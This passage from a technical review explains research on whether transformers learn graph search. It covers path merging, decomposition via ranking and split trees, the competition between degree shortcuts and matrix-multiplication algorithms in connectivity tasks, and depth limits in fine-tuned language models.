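The path-star result differs from that of Bachmann and Nagarajan, whose networks never beat guessing on such graphs under ordinary training, but the two set-ups also differ. Saparov and colleagues mixed arms of many lengths, while Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each network on graphs of one fixed shape. Saparov and colleagues also used networks without causal attention and trained them on a fresh graph each time instead of a fixed set. Because the set-ups differ in several ways at once, the comparison doesn't show which difference led to the different results.

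Training followed much the same pattern when the edges were written as sentences instead of a bare list. Each edge became a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and the network had to find the next step in a proof. It again had more difficulty as the graphs grew larger.

### Merging paths

Saparov and colleagues propose that these networks search from every node at once. Each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from that node or, in the backward version, the set of nodes that can reach it. In each layer, attention finds a node at the edge of this set and merges a copy of that node's set into it.

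Take the chain 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8→9, with 1 as the start and 9 as the goal. In the backward version, the set for node 9 grows like this:

| Layer | Node 9 copies from | Set it copies | Set for node 9 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8, 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 7, 8 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 5, 6, 7 | 5 to 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 9 |

All the other nodes do the same at the same time, so node 5 has a set ready for node 9 to copy in layer 4. After four layers, the set for the goal covers a path of eight edges. The answer is the neighbour of the start that belongs to this set, here node 2. If the start had other neighbours that led elsewhere, they would not be in the set. One more layer would double the distance again. Ma and Sojoudi prove a similar result for transformers that write out a depth-first search. From the third layer on, each added layer doubles how far the network can check before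 it makes a move.

To test whether a trained network works this way, Saparov and colleagues analysed its computation on one puzzle at a time. They set single attention weights to zero or to a large value, and kept those where this lowered the score of the network's answer or disturbed an important later step. Next they replaced node names in the input with unused ones, or erased positions, to see what information each of these attention steps relied on. Then they worked up from the first layer, checking that each step could have received that information from earlier steps. They counted a puzzle as explained by path merging only if an unbroken series of merges led from every node on the correct path to the final output.

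In the network trained on the full range of balanced graphs, between 92% and 99% of puzzles met this standard, depending on the lookahead. At most 5% did in an untrained network, so the mechanism clearly came from training.

It is less clear whether the machinery produces the answers. The network trained on naive graphs met the same standard on 88% of puzzles with a lookahead of 5 but solved only 26% of such puzzles. The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 met it on 84% of puzzles with a lookahead of 19, where it was guessing. So a network can carry out the merges along the right path and still name the wrong node. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms or rules of thumb may be at work on some puzzles.

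The merges help explain why the network could not search far beyond a lookahead of 12. Only about 65% to 80% of them combined the largest sets available. A network that always merged the largest sets would cover longer distances without further training, but this network's training did not reward it for reaching beyond 12.

Saparov and colleagues also checked the direction of the search. The network trained on the full range searched backward from the goal, and its first four layers mostly copied from nodes 1, 1, 2 and 4 places back, as in the table above. The network trained on shorter lookaheads seemed to work backward in layers 1 and 4 and forward in layers 2 and 3. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the random starting weights may decide the direction, but they could not test this because they had only one network of each kind.

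### Larger graphs and larger networks

The accuracies above come from successful runs. To see how often training succeeds, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of different maximum sizes, with 14 random seeds for each size. As the maximum size increased, the share of successful seeds fell to nearly zero. Frydenlund reads their plot as showing that fewer than 20% of runs succeeded once the graphs had more than 40 nodes.

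Larger networks did not fix this. Networks of 0.9, 1.3, 6 and 60 million weights were trained with four seeds each, with the maximum graph size held at 31 nodes. All of them first fell to a plateau at a loss near 1. The larger ones reached it sooner, but how long a network stayed there had no clear relation to its size. Switching to causal attention and a more modern position encoding did not change how the results scaled.

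The loss plateaus near 1, about what the network would get by guessing among two or three neighbours of the start, so it probably can't yet tell which of them leads to the goal.

The length of the plateau is hard to reconcile with the idea that search grows smoothly out of easier cases, because the training data included easier cases throughout. At a lookahead of 1, the goal is the answer, and at a lookahead of 2, the answer is one edge away from the goal. In graphs of up to 31 nodes, these make up roughly two in fifteen puzzles. A network would benefit from learning to solve even these alone, yet many runs stayed on the plateau for a long time or never left it. Easier cases may make the slope steeper, but they don't guarantee that training finds it.

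The experiment also changes two things at once. A larger maximum size adds edges to search through and widens the range of lookaheads, so easy cases make up a smaller share of the training set. Saparov and colleagues did not separate the two effects, and a training set that kept the share of easy cases constant might scale better. They name curriculum learning as one possible remedy and don't rule out that much larger networks would behave differently. They predict that standard training will not teach future transformers to search, but this is a long extrapolation because their largest network was tiny compared with a current language model.

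### Writing out the search

Saparov and colleagues also tried two ways of letting the network write down its steps, and both ran into trouble on larger graphs.

In the depth-first version, the input contained the graph and the search trace so far, which listed the nodes already visited, including dead ends. The network had to predict the next node in the trace. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, which fits the expectation that a single search step needs only a fixed number of layers. Learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation in total.

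The hard steps in a trace are the returns from a dead end to a node visited long before. These long returns are as rare in random graphs as long lookaheads. Saparov and colleagues made the network much more reliable at them by inserting blank tokens at random between the visited nodes during training. The blank tokens did not make larger graphs any easier to learn.

The other version, selection-inference, splits each step in two. The network first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited neighbour, then names one of those neighbours. The networks did well at selection, even though it involves comparing the whole list of visited nodes with the whole graph, but they did poorly at naming the neighbour when the graphs were large. Naming a neighbour requires no lookahead, only finding an edge from the selected node to a node that hasn't been visited. Some of the apparent failure to plan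 in large graphs may therefore come from difficulty looking up edges and visited nodes.

### Small changes to the path-star puzzle

Frydenlund trained small eight-layer transformers with causal attention, which most language models also use, on graphs with *k* from 2 to 5, using teacher forcing. Each run lasted 100 million examples, and each setting had five seeds. A run counted as a success if the network wrote out more than 95% of the paths correctly.

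Under ordinary training, none of the 40 runs did detectably better than guessing, even on the smallest graphs, which had nine nodes. Frydenlund generated a new graph for every example, so the networks could not have memorised the first nodes the way Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks did. Memorisation may have worsened the results of the earlier experiments, but ordinary training can fail without it.

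The order of the edges mattered. A network with causal attention that follows a path through a shuffled list needs different rules depending on which of two edges comes first. When Frydenlund listed the edges of each arm in order from the centre outward, still interleaved with those of the other arms, most runs with *m* = 4 succeeded. Saparov and colleagues did not use causal attention, which may be one reason their networks could handle path-star graphs.

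Frydenlund went back to fully shuffled edges for the remaining experiments, and changed one part of the training at a time:

- **Masking.** The training procedure hides some of the correct earlier nodes from the network.
- **Ranking future nodes.** At each position, the network must score all the remaining nodes of the path in the right order, and above every other node.
- **Split trees.** Most training graphs have a goal arm that forks, while the test graphs are ordinary path-star graphs.
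- **Sampled goals.** The goal can be any node on the arm during training, but is always the last one in the test.
- **Mixed lengths.** The arms have different lengths from one graph to the next.

The table shows how many of 20 runs succeeded (four values of *k* with five seeds each), unless it gives another total. A dash means Frydenlund did not run the experiment. For mixed lengths, *m* is the longest arm in the mixture.

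| Training | *m* = 4 | *m* = 6 | *m* = 8 | *m* = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Edges of each arm in order | 18 | 8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Masking at random positions | 17 | 9 | 2 | – |
| Ranking future nodes | 19 | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| Split trees | 20 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Sampled goals | 16 | 12 | – | – |
| Mixed lengths | 20 | 4 | 3 | 0 of 5 |

Some of these changes alter the text that the network reads, one alters the loss, and others alter the graphs. Frydenlund argues that they all work by decomposition, meaning that each rewards the network for carrying out part of the backward search.

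### What each change rewards

In the earlier path 7, 5, 1, 8, the Clever Hans shortcut lets the network copy the 1 once it is given the 5.

Masking hides the 5, so the network has to find the 1 from the goal. This takes one backward lookup, which is also the first step toward finding the 5. With longer arms, masking can also hide a node but leave the one before it visible, and the network can then work forward from the visible node instead. Frydenlund isn't sure whether practice at working forward helps the network work backward.

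Ranking gives the densest reward. Write σ(*u*) for the score that the network gives to node *u*. For every pair of nodes on the path in which *u* comes before *v*, the loss includes the term

max(0, 1 − (σ(*u*) − σ(*v*))),

which is zero only if *u* scores at least one point more than *v*. Similar terms push every node on the path above every node elsewhere. At the first position, the network should therefore rank 5 above 1, 1 above 8, and all three above the nodes of the other arms. A network that can do only one backward lookup can already move the 1 above those other nodes, and its loss falls. Each further lookup lets it move up another node. The comparison with nodes off the path proved crucial in Frydenlund's early trials.

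*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a paper mainly about ordinary text, offers independent support for ranking. It compared several training methods on path-star graphs. On the hardest graphs, which had five arms and a path length of 5, only the network trained to rank upcoming tokens reached perfect accuracy. Networks trained to predict several exact future tokens failed, even when they predicted four at a time.

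In a split tree, the arm that leads to the goal sometimes forks, and the network has to write out the side branch before the branch with the goal. At each fork it must work out which of two nodes leads to the goal, and it can't copy the answer because two edges leave the fork. Each fork is therefore a small path-star puzzle with two arms, closer to the goal than the main puzzle. These small puzzles helped even when the main puzzle had five arms.

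Only 9 of 40 runs succeeded with a more general kind of tree, whose forks have up to four branches. The side branches in these trees can come in any order, so Frydenlund trained the network to spread its probability evenly over them. But a network that has failed to learn the path-star task also spreads its probability evenly over the neighbours of the centre, and Frydenlund suspects that the training reinforced this behaviour.

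Sampled goals and mixed lengths provide smaller puzzles directly. The network can copy the goal if it is 5, but needs one backward lookup if it is 1 and two if it is 8. Neither method interferes with the Clever Hans shortcut, and the networks still use it for every node after the first. This is Frydenlund's best evidence against the idea that the shortcut must be removed before search can develop.

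One control experiment supports this reading. When Frydenlund varied the number of arms instead of their length, none of 15 runs succeeded. The variety in the training graphs therefore has to include puzzles that take fewer lookups.

The smaller puzzles created by sampled goals and mixed lengths give the network only one useful target per example, the first node, because it can predict the rest using the shortcut. Masking, ranking and split trees give it several. Frydenlund thinks this may be why mixed lengths did so poorly beyond *m* = 4. Combining mixed lengths with sampled goals raised the number of successful runs at *m* = 8 from 3 to 8 out of 20.

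These results are also easy to miss. Frydenlund reports that another team had already tried sampled goals to test whether decomposition would help, and found no benefit. Only 3 of 20 runs succeeded in settings closer to those of Bachmann and Nagarajan (a fixed training set, 100 possible node names and the goal placed after the graph), compared with 16 of 20 in the new settings.

### Is the hard part planning?

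If the scratchpad contains the arm in reverse, the task becomes trivial, as Bachmann and Nagarajan had found with paths written backward. Frydenlund tested whether a network would discover this trick. In one version, the network could list the nodes of the correct arm in any order before writing out the path. The networks didn't find the reverse order, which would have been the easiest. They still learned the task on small graphs, because a list in random order forces them to connect nodes that are several edges apart. At *m* = 8, only 7 of 20 runs succeeded.

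In another version, the network had to write the first and last node of every arm, in pairs, sorted by node name. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. In the other runs, the networks learned to identify and sort the first nodes, which are next to the centre, and the last nodes, which have no outgoing edge, but could not match them up. With four arms, a network that had correctly written the first node of an arm chose the matching last node one time in four, then one time in three for the next arm, then one time in two, as it excluded the nodes it had already used.

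This pairing task requires no choice between arms, because once the network has written down the first node, a single chain of edges leads to the last one. Frydenlund therefore concludes that the hard part of the path-star task is reconstructing an arm within a single pass, and that planning has little to do with it. Saparov and colleagues' networks had trouble naming an unvisited neighbour, which also points to this conclusion.

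The backward solution never compares alternatives, so the path-star graph can't show whether a network could learn to compare them. The pairing experiment does show that having to follow several steps can be enough by itself to make a network fail. It also agrees with a central point in Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument, because the pairing scratchpad doesn't reward the network for getting halfway along an arm, so the network again has to learn several lookups before any of them helps.

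The main disagreement is about how much the failure shows. Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed the training method and expected similar failures in less artificial tasks. Frydenlund replied that several of the successful methods keep both next-token prediction and teacher forcing, and that a task that becomes learnable with such minor changes is too fragile to support a general claim. Richer tasks usually contain smaller versions of themselves, so the problem should be milder there. That seems plausible, but Frydenlund did not test it on natural text either.

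### How much decomposition explains

Every method in the table fails more often as the arms get longer. Some of the failed runs needed more training. With ranking at *m* = 11, all 20 runs were well above chance when training ended, including the seven that missed the 95% mark, and Saparov and colleagues trained their best networks on almost nine times as many examples. With split trees at *m* = 11, by contrast, only 2 of 20 runs had risen clearly above chance.

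Frydenlund suspects that the smaller puzzles have to closely resemble the main one, differing only in the number of steps, and that path-star graphs are too rigid to provide such puzzles. Balanced graphs should come closer to doing so, which might be another reason they work so well, besides removing shortcuts. But networks trained on balanced graphs also fail more often as the graphs grow, and Frydenlund accepts that graph shape can't be the whole problem.

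Experiments with questions instead of graphs show a similar limit. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models to answer, without writing out the intermediate steps, questions that take several hops from one fact to the next. When the training set contained only the hardest questions, the amount of data needed grew exponentially with the number of hops. Adding easier questions and introducing questions in stages, starting with two hops, greatly reduced this growth, though more hops still required more data.

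Theoretical work confirms that easier cases can be enough, at least in simplified settings. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies *k*-fold composition, in which *k* functions are applied in sequence, each to the output of the one before. It proves that a transformer can learn this task from a curriculum of increasing difficulty, and also from a mixture of easy and hard cases, which produces the same progression by itself. The paper notes that training on such a mixture is equivalent, on average, to predicting the results of several hops at once for each input. This gives a mathematical reason to group mixed lengths with methods such as ranking, as Frydenlund does.

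The proofs for search itself build in more of the solution. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an agent that explores a tree it cannot see in advance. Training on trees of depth 1 teaches the agent most of what it needs, but it does not reliably go back up after trying all the branches below a node. A second stage freezes most of the weights and teaches this step on trees of depth 2, after which the agent can search deeper trees than it has trained on. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer learns depth-first search, but they fix the first layer in advance and use a curriculum that treats all node names alike. These results show that a well-designed sequence of easy problems can lead to search, but not that a network needs one.

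Frydenlund claims that decomposition is necessary but does not explain why, and calls the underlying difficulty an open question. One possible explanation for the difficulty was that the answer depends too heavily on a single token, the goal, since changing it changes the whole path. To test this, Frydenlund gave the network several nodes of the correct arm as hints. The hints helped on small graphs, but a single sampled goal helped more. This favours decomposition over sensitivity to the goal token, but is not conclusive. The theorem of Abbe and colleagues comes closest to proving that decomposition is necessary, but it concerns a different task and a transformer without causal attention.

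The claim is also hard to test, because nobody has defined decomposition precisely. Split trees help even though their forks have two branches and the test graphs have up to five arms, so the smaller puzzles need not match the main one exactly. If the definition is loose enough, almost any successful change to the training could be called decomposition after the fact.

One of Frydenlund's own results is still hard to reconcile with this view. When the edges of each arm came in order, 18 of 20 runs learned the task at *m* = 4. All the graphs in each run had the same shape, so the training set contained no easier versions of the puzzle. The network also saw every correct earlier node, and the Clever Hans shortcut was fully available. Frydenlund attributes the success to removing a separate obstacle, the causal constraint, but the result means that a network can sometimes learn a backward search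 of this length without starting from smaller puzzles.

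## The view that shortcuts compete with search

Ye and colleagues found that a network that improves early in training may be learning a shortcut instead of search, even if search grows out of easier cases. Their networks learned to decide connectivity in random graphs almost perfectly, but they relied partly on a rule that ignores paths and uses the number of edges at each node. Abbe and colleagues had noticed a similar rule in their random graphs and designed the cycle task to exclude it. Ye and colleagues kept the random graphs and worked out which of them strengthen the rule and which strengthen a real algorithm.

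### Finding connections by multiplying matrices

The graphs in this study are undirected, so every edge runs both ways. The network receives each graph as an adjacency matrix *A*, with one row and one column for each node. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if an edge joins nodes *i* and *j*, and 0 otherwise. Ye and colleagues also give each node an edge to itself, called a self-loop, by setting every diagonal entry to 1.

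For the chain 1–2–3–4, the matrix and its next two powers are:

| Node | *A* | *A*² | *A*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 2 2 1 0 | 4 5 3 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 0 | 2 3 2 1 | 5 7 6 3 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 1 | 1 2 3 2 | 3 6 7 5 |
| 4 | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 2 2 | 1 3 5 4 |

The entries of *A*^*k* count the walks of *k* steps between two nodes, where each step follows an edge or a self-loop. Nodes 1 and 4 are three edges apart, so their entry (the last one in the first row) is 0 in *A* and *A*² and 1 in *A*³. The entry for nodes 1 and 3 becomes positive in *A*² and is 3 in *A*³, because the extra step can be a self-loop at node 1, 2 or 3. Without self-loops, it would be 0 in *A*³, because no walk along exactly three edges of this chain connects them.

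With self-loops, an entry that becomes positive stays positive in all higher powers of *A*. If no path joins two nodes, their entry is 0 in every power. A solver can therefore find which nodes are connected by raising *A* to a power at least as large as the diameter, which is 3 here, and checking which entries are positive.

This method follows all walks at once and shows only whether a path exists. To find a path, a solver can move to any neighbour from which the goal is still reachable. The depth-first search that Ma and Sojoudi construct relies on a test of this kind, which computes for each neighbour a number that is positive exactly when the goal lies within a fixed number of steps. The test does not show which neighbour is closest to the goal.

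### Why each layer triples the reach

Ye and colleagues proved their results for a simplified network, the disentangled transformer. An ordinary transformer adds each layer's result to the existing vectors, which makes it hard to trace what each layer contributed. The simplified version puts the result in new columns beside the old ones. Each node has one row in a table *h*, which starts as the identity matrix (1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere) followed by *A*. With *n* nodes and a weight matrix *W*, a layer computes the new columns as

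(1/*n*) · ReLU(*h W h*ᵀ) · *h*

The product *h W h*ᵀ gives every pair of nodes a score, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. Multiplying by *h* then copies information between rows in proportion to the scores. After the last layer, the network adds up all the blocks of *n* columns and classifies two nodes as connected if the total for that pair is positive.

Suppose *W* is the identity matrix, so the score measures how much two rows overlap, and suppose each row marks the nodes within *m* steps. Two rows then overlap if their nodes are at most 2*m* steps apart. The second row reaches *m* steps beyond its own node, so copying it extends the first row's reach to 3*m*. The layer therefore turns *A*^*m* into *A*^(2*m*) · *A*^*m* = *A*^(3*m*). The input rows reach 1 step, so after *L* layers the reach is 3^*L* steps. The path merging that Saparov and colleagues proposed only doubles the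 reach, because each node copies from a node already in its own set.

Ye and colleagues also proved that 3^*L* is the exact limit for networks without negative weights. Every such network with *L* layers makes a mistake on some graph of diameter 3^*L* + 1. The proof has two cases. In the first, the network gives a positive score to some pair of disconnected nodes. Only a limited number of nodes and edges can contribute to that score, so a new graph can keep those and connect the remaining nodes in a chain that is too long. The network still makes the mistake because, without negative weights, nothing can cancel the positive score. In the second case, the network never gives a disconnected pair a positive score. Then each layer at most triples the distance information travels, so the network misses a pair 3^*L* + 1 steps apart. The construction works if the graph has at least (7/3) · 3^*L*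 + 2 nodes, which is 9 nodes for one layer and 23 for two.

Trained networks had the same limit, even though training allowed negative weights. A simplified two-layer network was at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 steps apart but unreliable beyond that, and a three-layer one was reliable up to 27 steps. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps, using a slightly looser threshold of 95% accuracy.

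### Two chains and two cliques

Having the capacity to implement the algorithm did not ensure that a network learned it. In their opening experiment, Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, with an 8% chance of an edge between each pair of nodes. Training used a billion graphs, each only once. More than 10^57 such graphs are possible, so memorising them would not have helped. A graph counted as solved only if the network was right about every pair of nodes.

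The networks solved almost all new random graphs. Ye and colleagues then tested them on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, and on graphs made of two separate cliques of ten nodes. In a clique, every node has an edge to every other. The networks solved almost none of either kind. Adding layers and trying many other training settings did not help.

This measure is strict, because a graph of 20 nodes has 190 pairs, and a network that got each pair right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 15% of the graphs. The scores therefore don't show that the networks were guessing, but they do show that the networks weren't simply multiplying matrices, since that method would have solved every graph in both tests. The ends of a ten-node chain are 9 steps apart, which is exactly the capacity of two layers.

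The cliques are even stronger evidence, because all connected pairs in them are direct neighbours, so distance can't explain the failure. A rule based on degree (a node's number of neighbours) can explain it. Each node in a clique has nine neighbours, compared with an average of about 1.5 in the training graphs. In a random graph, two nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large component (a part of the graph whose nodes are all linked by paths), so predicting that they are connected is reasonable. In the two-clique graph, that prediction is wrong for every pair with one node in each clique.

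### Two channels in the weights

Ye and colleagues used a symmetry of the problem to separate this rule from the algorithm. The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so renumbering them should change nothing except the order of the answers. They proved that if every layer of a simplified network has this symmetry and no weight is negative, each *n* × *n* block of the weight matrix has the form

*aI* + *bJ*

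Here *I* is the identity matrix, *J* is a matrix with 1 in every entry, and *a* and *b* are numbers that can differ from block to block. The *a* terms make up the algorithmic channel, which scores two nodes by how much their rows overlap. The *b* terms make up the heuristic or degree channel, which scores them by summing each row and multiplying the two sums.

We can add nodes 5 and 6, joined only to each other, to the earlier chain 1–2–3–4. Counting self-loops, row 1 of the adjacency matrix marks nodes 1 and 2, row 3 marks nodes 2, 3 and 4, and row 5 marks nodes 5 and 6.

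| Pair | Connected? | Overlap of rows | Product of row sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | yes | 1 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 1 and 5 | no | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The disconnected pair has zero overlap but a nonzero product of row sums, because that product depends only on how many edges each node has. In deeper layers, the degree channel can also use the number of longer walks that leave each node, which is still a property of each node on its own.

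The proof assumes the symmetry, but simplified networks with one, two and three layers developed blocks of approximately this form when trained from random weights without that constraint.

Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer network on 4,096 random graphs of eight nodes and tracked how much each of the two channels contributed to the sum of the squared weights. Both shares rose for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the algorithmic share kept rising while the degree share fell. These shares measure the size of the weights, which is not quite the same as their influence on the answers.

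### Which graphs strengthen which channel

The training loss treats each pair of nodes as a separate yes-or-no question. In the theoretical analysis, the network converts a pair's score *z* into a probability *p* = 1 − e^(−α*z*) that the two nodes are connected, where α is a positive constant. Strengthening the degree channel raises scores for connected and disconnected pairs alike. Let *D* be the rate at which it raises the score of a given pair. The slope of the loss is then proportional to the average, over the training graphs, of

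(sum of *D* over disconnected pairs) − (sum of *D* · (1 − *p*)/*p* over connected pairs)

Training weakens the degree channel if this average is positive and strengthens it if the average is negative.

The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* explains the two phases. Early in training, *p* is low even for connected pairs. At *p* = 0.1 the factor is 9, so one connected pair has as much effect as nine disconnected pairs with the same *D*, and the degree channel grows. Connected pairs also strengthen the algorithmic channel. Once *p* reaches 0.99 for the easy connected pairs, their factor is only about 0.01. The disconnected pairs then outweigh them, and the degree channel shrinks.

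A connected pair beyond the network's capacity upsets this balance. The algorithmic channel cannot raise its score, however long training lasts. At *p* = 0.01 the factor is 99, and it stays that high until the degree channel raises the score instead. The effect of a training graph therefore depends both on its diameter and on whether it is connected:

| Training graph | Algorithmic channel | Degree channel |
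|---|---|---|
| Within capacity, connected | Grows until the network is sure of every pair | Grows until the network is sure of every pair |
| Within capacity, disconnected | Grows until the network is sure of every connected pair | Shrinks once the disconnected pairs outweigh the connected ones |
| Beyond capacity, connected | Grows only through pairs within reach | Grows, and pairs out of reach keep it growing |
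| Beyond capacity, disconnected | Grows only through pairs within reach | Grows or shrinks, depending on the balance |

Ye and colleagues proved these directions for a network in which the degree channel is still at zero.

### Restricting the training graphs

An easy remedy, according to this analysis, is to leave out training graphs whose diameter exceeds the network's capacity. Ye and colleagues call this the data lever. They tried it first on the one-layer network, which has a capacity of 3. When they trained the network only on eight-node graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the algorithmic channel's share rose to nearly 100% and the degree channel's fell to zero.

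They then varied the limit on the diameter and tested the networks on pairs of separate chains:

| Largest diameter in training | Chains of length 2 | Chains of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Learned | Not learned |
| 3 (the capacity) | Learned | Learned |
| 4 | Struggled | Struggled |

These results held only for some edge densities. With the limit at 3, the network learned the algorithm when the chance of an edge was between about 10% and 32%.

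The result in the first row complicates the idea that networks learn to search by building on easier cases. Training graphs with diameters up to 2 contained no pairs beyond the network's capacity, but the network did not extend its method to chains of length 3, which were also within that capacity. To handle those chains, it needed training graphs at its limit. Saparov and colleagues saw something similar in a larger network, whose accuracy declined once problems required slightly more lookahead than any in its training data.

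Networks that run the same layer repeatedly may depend less on such cases. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves, for a simplified version of such a network, that extra repetitions at test time can solve harder connectivity problems than those in training. The network gives the exact answer only within a limited range of repetitions, because training has to balance spreading information far enough against keeping separate components apart. There is much the same conflict between Ye and colleagues' two channels.

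The one-layer network can tolerate a small share of oversized graphs in training, which qualifies the last row of the table. Ye and colleagues found this by mixing graphs within and beyond capacity in different proportions. The network still solved the chain graphs perfectly as long as the algorithmic channel held more than roughly 90% of the squared weights. They concluded that there must be a threshold share of oversized graphs below which the algorithm survives, but they did not derive its value.

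The remedy also worked for ordinary transformers. Ye and colleagues repeated the opening experiment with the same two-layer design but left out all training graphs with a diameter above 9. The network trained on the remaining graphs learned to solve graphs made of two ten-node chains, which the network trained on unrestricted graphs still failed to solve, and it also did better on the two cliques. This matters because ordinary transformers don't have to satisfy the assumptions of the proofs and could learn a third kind of solution, such as an internal map that places connected nodes close together.

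Another way to discourage the degree rule is to make it useless, as Saparov and colleagues tried to do with their balanced graphs. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) does this by pairing a random 20-node tree with a copy that has the same shape but different node names. The network has to decide which of two candidate nodes is reachable from the root of the first tree. One candidate is in that tree, up to 16 steps from the root, and the other is its counterpart in the copy. Both have the same depth and the same number of edges, so a rule based on these features is right only half the time.

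### What early progress means

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm can develop in small steps, because each layer of matrix multiplication connects more pairs correctly and each newly connected pair lowers the loss. But the degree rule also lowers the loss in small steps, and for a while the two develop together. A falling loss in this phase is therefore not evidence that search is developing. High accuracy on new graphs of the same kind is not evidence either, since the networks in the opening experiment also achieved it. To distinguish the algorithm from the rule, researchers have to test the network on graphs where the rule gives wrong answers, or look at the weights.

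In Frydenlund's experiments, the puzzles with long arms gave the network no useful signal, and adding easier ones was enough for it to start learning. Graphs beyond the network's capacity instead give a signal here that favours the shortcut. A training set with plenty of easy cases can still lead to the shortcut if it also contains enough connections that the network cannot follow.

This set-up makes it unusually easy for the network to start learning the algorithm. Each 20-node training graph provides questions about 190 pairs of nodes, including direct neighbours, so smaller versions of the problem are always present. The adjacency matrix also lists each node's neighbours in a single row, so the network doesn't have to find them in a shuffled list of edges. Even setting the weights to the identity matrix, which is about the simplest possible setting, implements the algorithm.

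In the cycle task, the network judges only one pair per graph and gets none of this help. Degree shortcuts can't work on this task, yet Abbe and colleagues' smallest network failed to learn it for cycles of seven nodes. Competition from a degree shortcut therefore can't be the general reason networks fail to learn search. It explains why one network ends up with a rule that is right most of the time, but not why another never does better than guessing.

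### What the proofs leave open

The proofs about training apply to the simplified transformer under further conditions. The weights are nonnegative and already have the form *aI* + *bJ*. Training uses the exact average gradient over all random graphs, some of which must be disconnected, and includes a small penalty on large weights. Under these conditions, training approaches points where no small permitted change to the weights lowers the loss, although it could in principle keep moving between several such points.

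The main theorem then states that the degree channel is zero at such a point if the disconnected pairs outweigh the connected ones there. Much of the argument depends on this condition, which Ye and colleagues assume rather than derive from the share of graphs beyond capacity. The theory therefore can't predict how many oversized graphs a network will tolerate, so that number has to come from experiments.

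The theorem's clearest case, a connected graph beyond capacity, was also rare in the opening experiment. With 20 nodes and an 8% chance of each edge, about four nodes per graph have no edges on average, so hardly any of the graphs are connected. Most of the out-of-reach pairs must have been in disconnected graphs, where the effect on the degree channel can be positive or negative. The success of the restricted training set suggests that the net effect favoured the shortcut, but the theorem doesn't establish this for disconnected graphs.

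Removing the degree channel doesn't guarantee that a network learns the full algorithm either. Ye and colleagues prove that a network without this channel can't connect nodes more than 3^*L* steps apart. They also show that the loss rewards the algorithmic channel for the connected pairs it can reach. These results don't ensure that training will extend the channel's reach to 3^*L*. In the network trained on diameters up to 2, for example, the reach stayed below that limit.

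### Can a rival help search begin?

Two solutions can compete late in training even if one helped the other get started, and Ye and colleagues' results do not rule this out. They calculated the effect of each kind of graph with the degree channel at zero, but early in training both channels are active and contribute to the same scores. In the restricted experiment, the algorithmic channel took over almost completely, so it did not need a strong degree channel in the end. A weak one may still have sped up its early learning.

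A case from outside graph problems shows that such help is possible. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label images of handwritten characters. Each example showed two labeled images, then a third from the same class as one of the first two. The network could find the matching image and copy its label. It could also learn each character's label during training and pick that label from the two shown.

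The network used the copying strategy first, but the memory-based strategy later replaced it. The two coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training examples. The second layer hardly changed during the transition. When Singh and colleagues gave earlier checkpoints the second layer from the end of training, the networks behaved much as before, except for checkpoints from the very start of training. Both strategies used the same second layer, and it was the first layer that changed its function.

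Because of this shared part, the competing strategies helped each other. In this set-up, copying could not emerge quickly on its own, and the slow development of the memory-based strategy made it possible. But copying could emerge only while the memory-based strategy was still incomplete. Ye and colleagues did not run the equivalent test for graph connectivity, which would hold the degree channel at zero from the first training step and measure whether the algorithmic channel takes longer to form.

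## Whether search is found when no easier problems are in the training data

Saparov and colleagues' networks learned from a mixture of short and long lookaheads, so their success doesn't show whether a network could have learned the long ones alone. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each network on graphs of a single shape, and in one experiment only on predicting the first node, but their shortest arms had four nodes. Xu and colleagues filled this gap in *The Depth Ceiling* by training each model on path-star graphs with one value of *m* and one value of *k*, and rewarding it only for naming the first node of the goal's arm. The model therefore had no shorter arms to practise on and no later nodes in the answer to copy with the Clever Hans shortcut.

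### One depth at a time

The smallest model was a transformer with 1.6 million weights and eight layers. For each combination of *m* and *k*, with *k* set to 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, it was trained for 500 passes over 100,000 graphs and tested on 2,048 new ones. The edges have no direction, so a solver that works back from the goal must also avoid returning along the edge it has just followed.

Xu and colleagues call their rescaled accuracy skill:

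skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a skill of 0.4 with two arms but about 0.67 with ten. A model counts as planning at a given *m* if it beats chance for even one value of *k*. With two arms and 2,048 test graphs, an accuracy of about 55% is enough to meet this criterion.

They also fine-tuned, or further trained, language models that had already learned from large amounts of text. These were OpenAI's GPT-4o and several of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose names include their size in billions of weights. The table shows the number of values of *k*, out of five, at which each model beat chance. A dash means that Xu and colleagues give no result.

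| Model | Training graphs | *m* = 3 | *m* = 4 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
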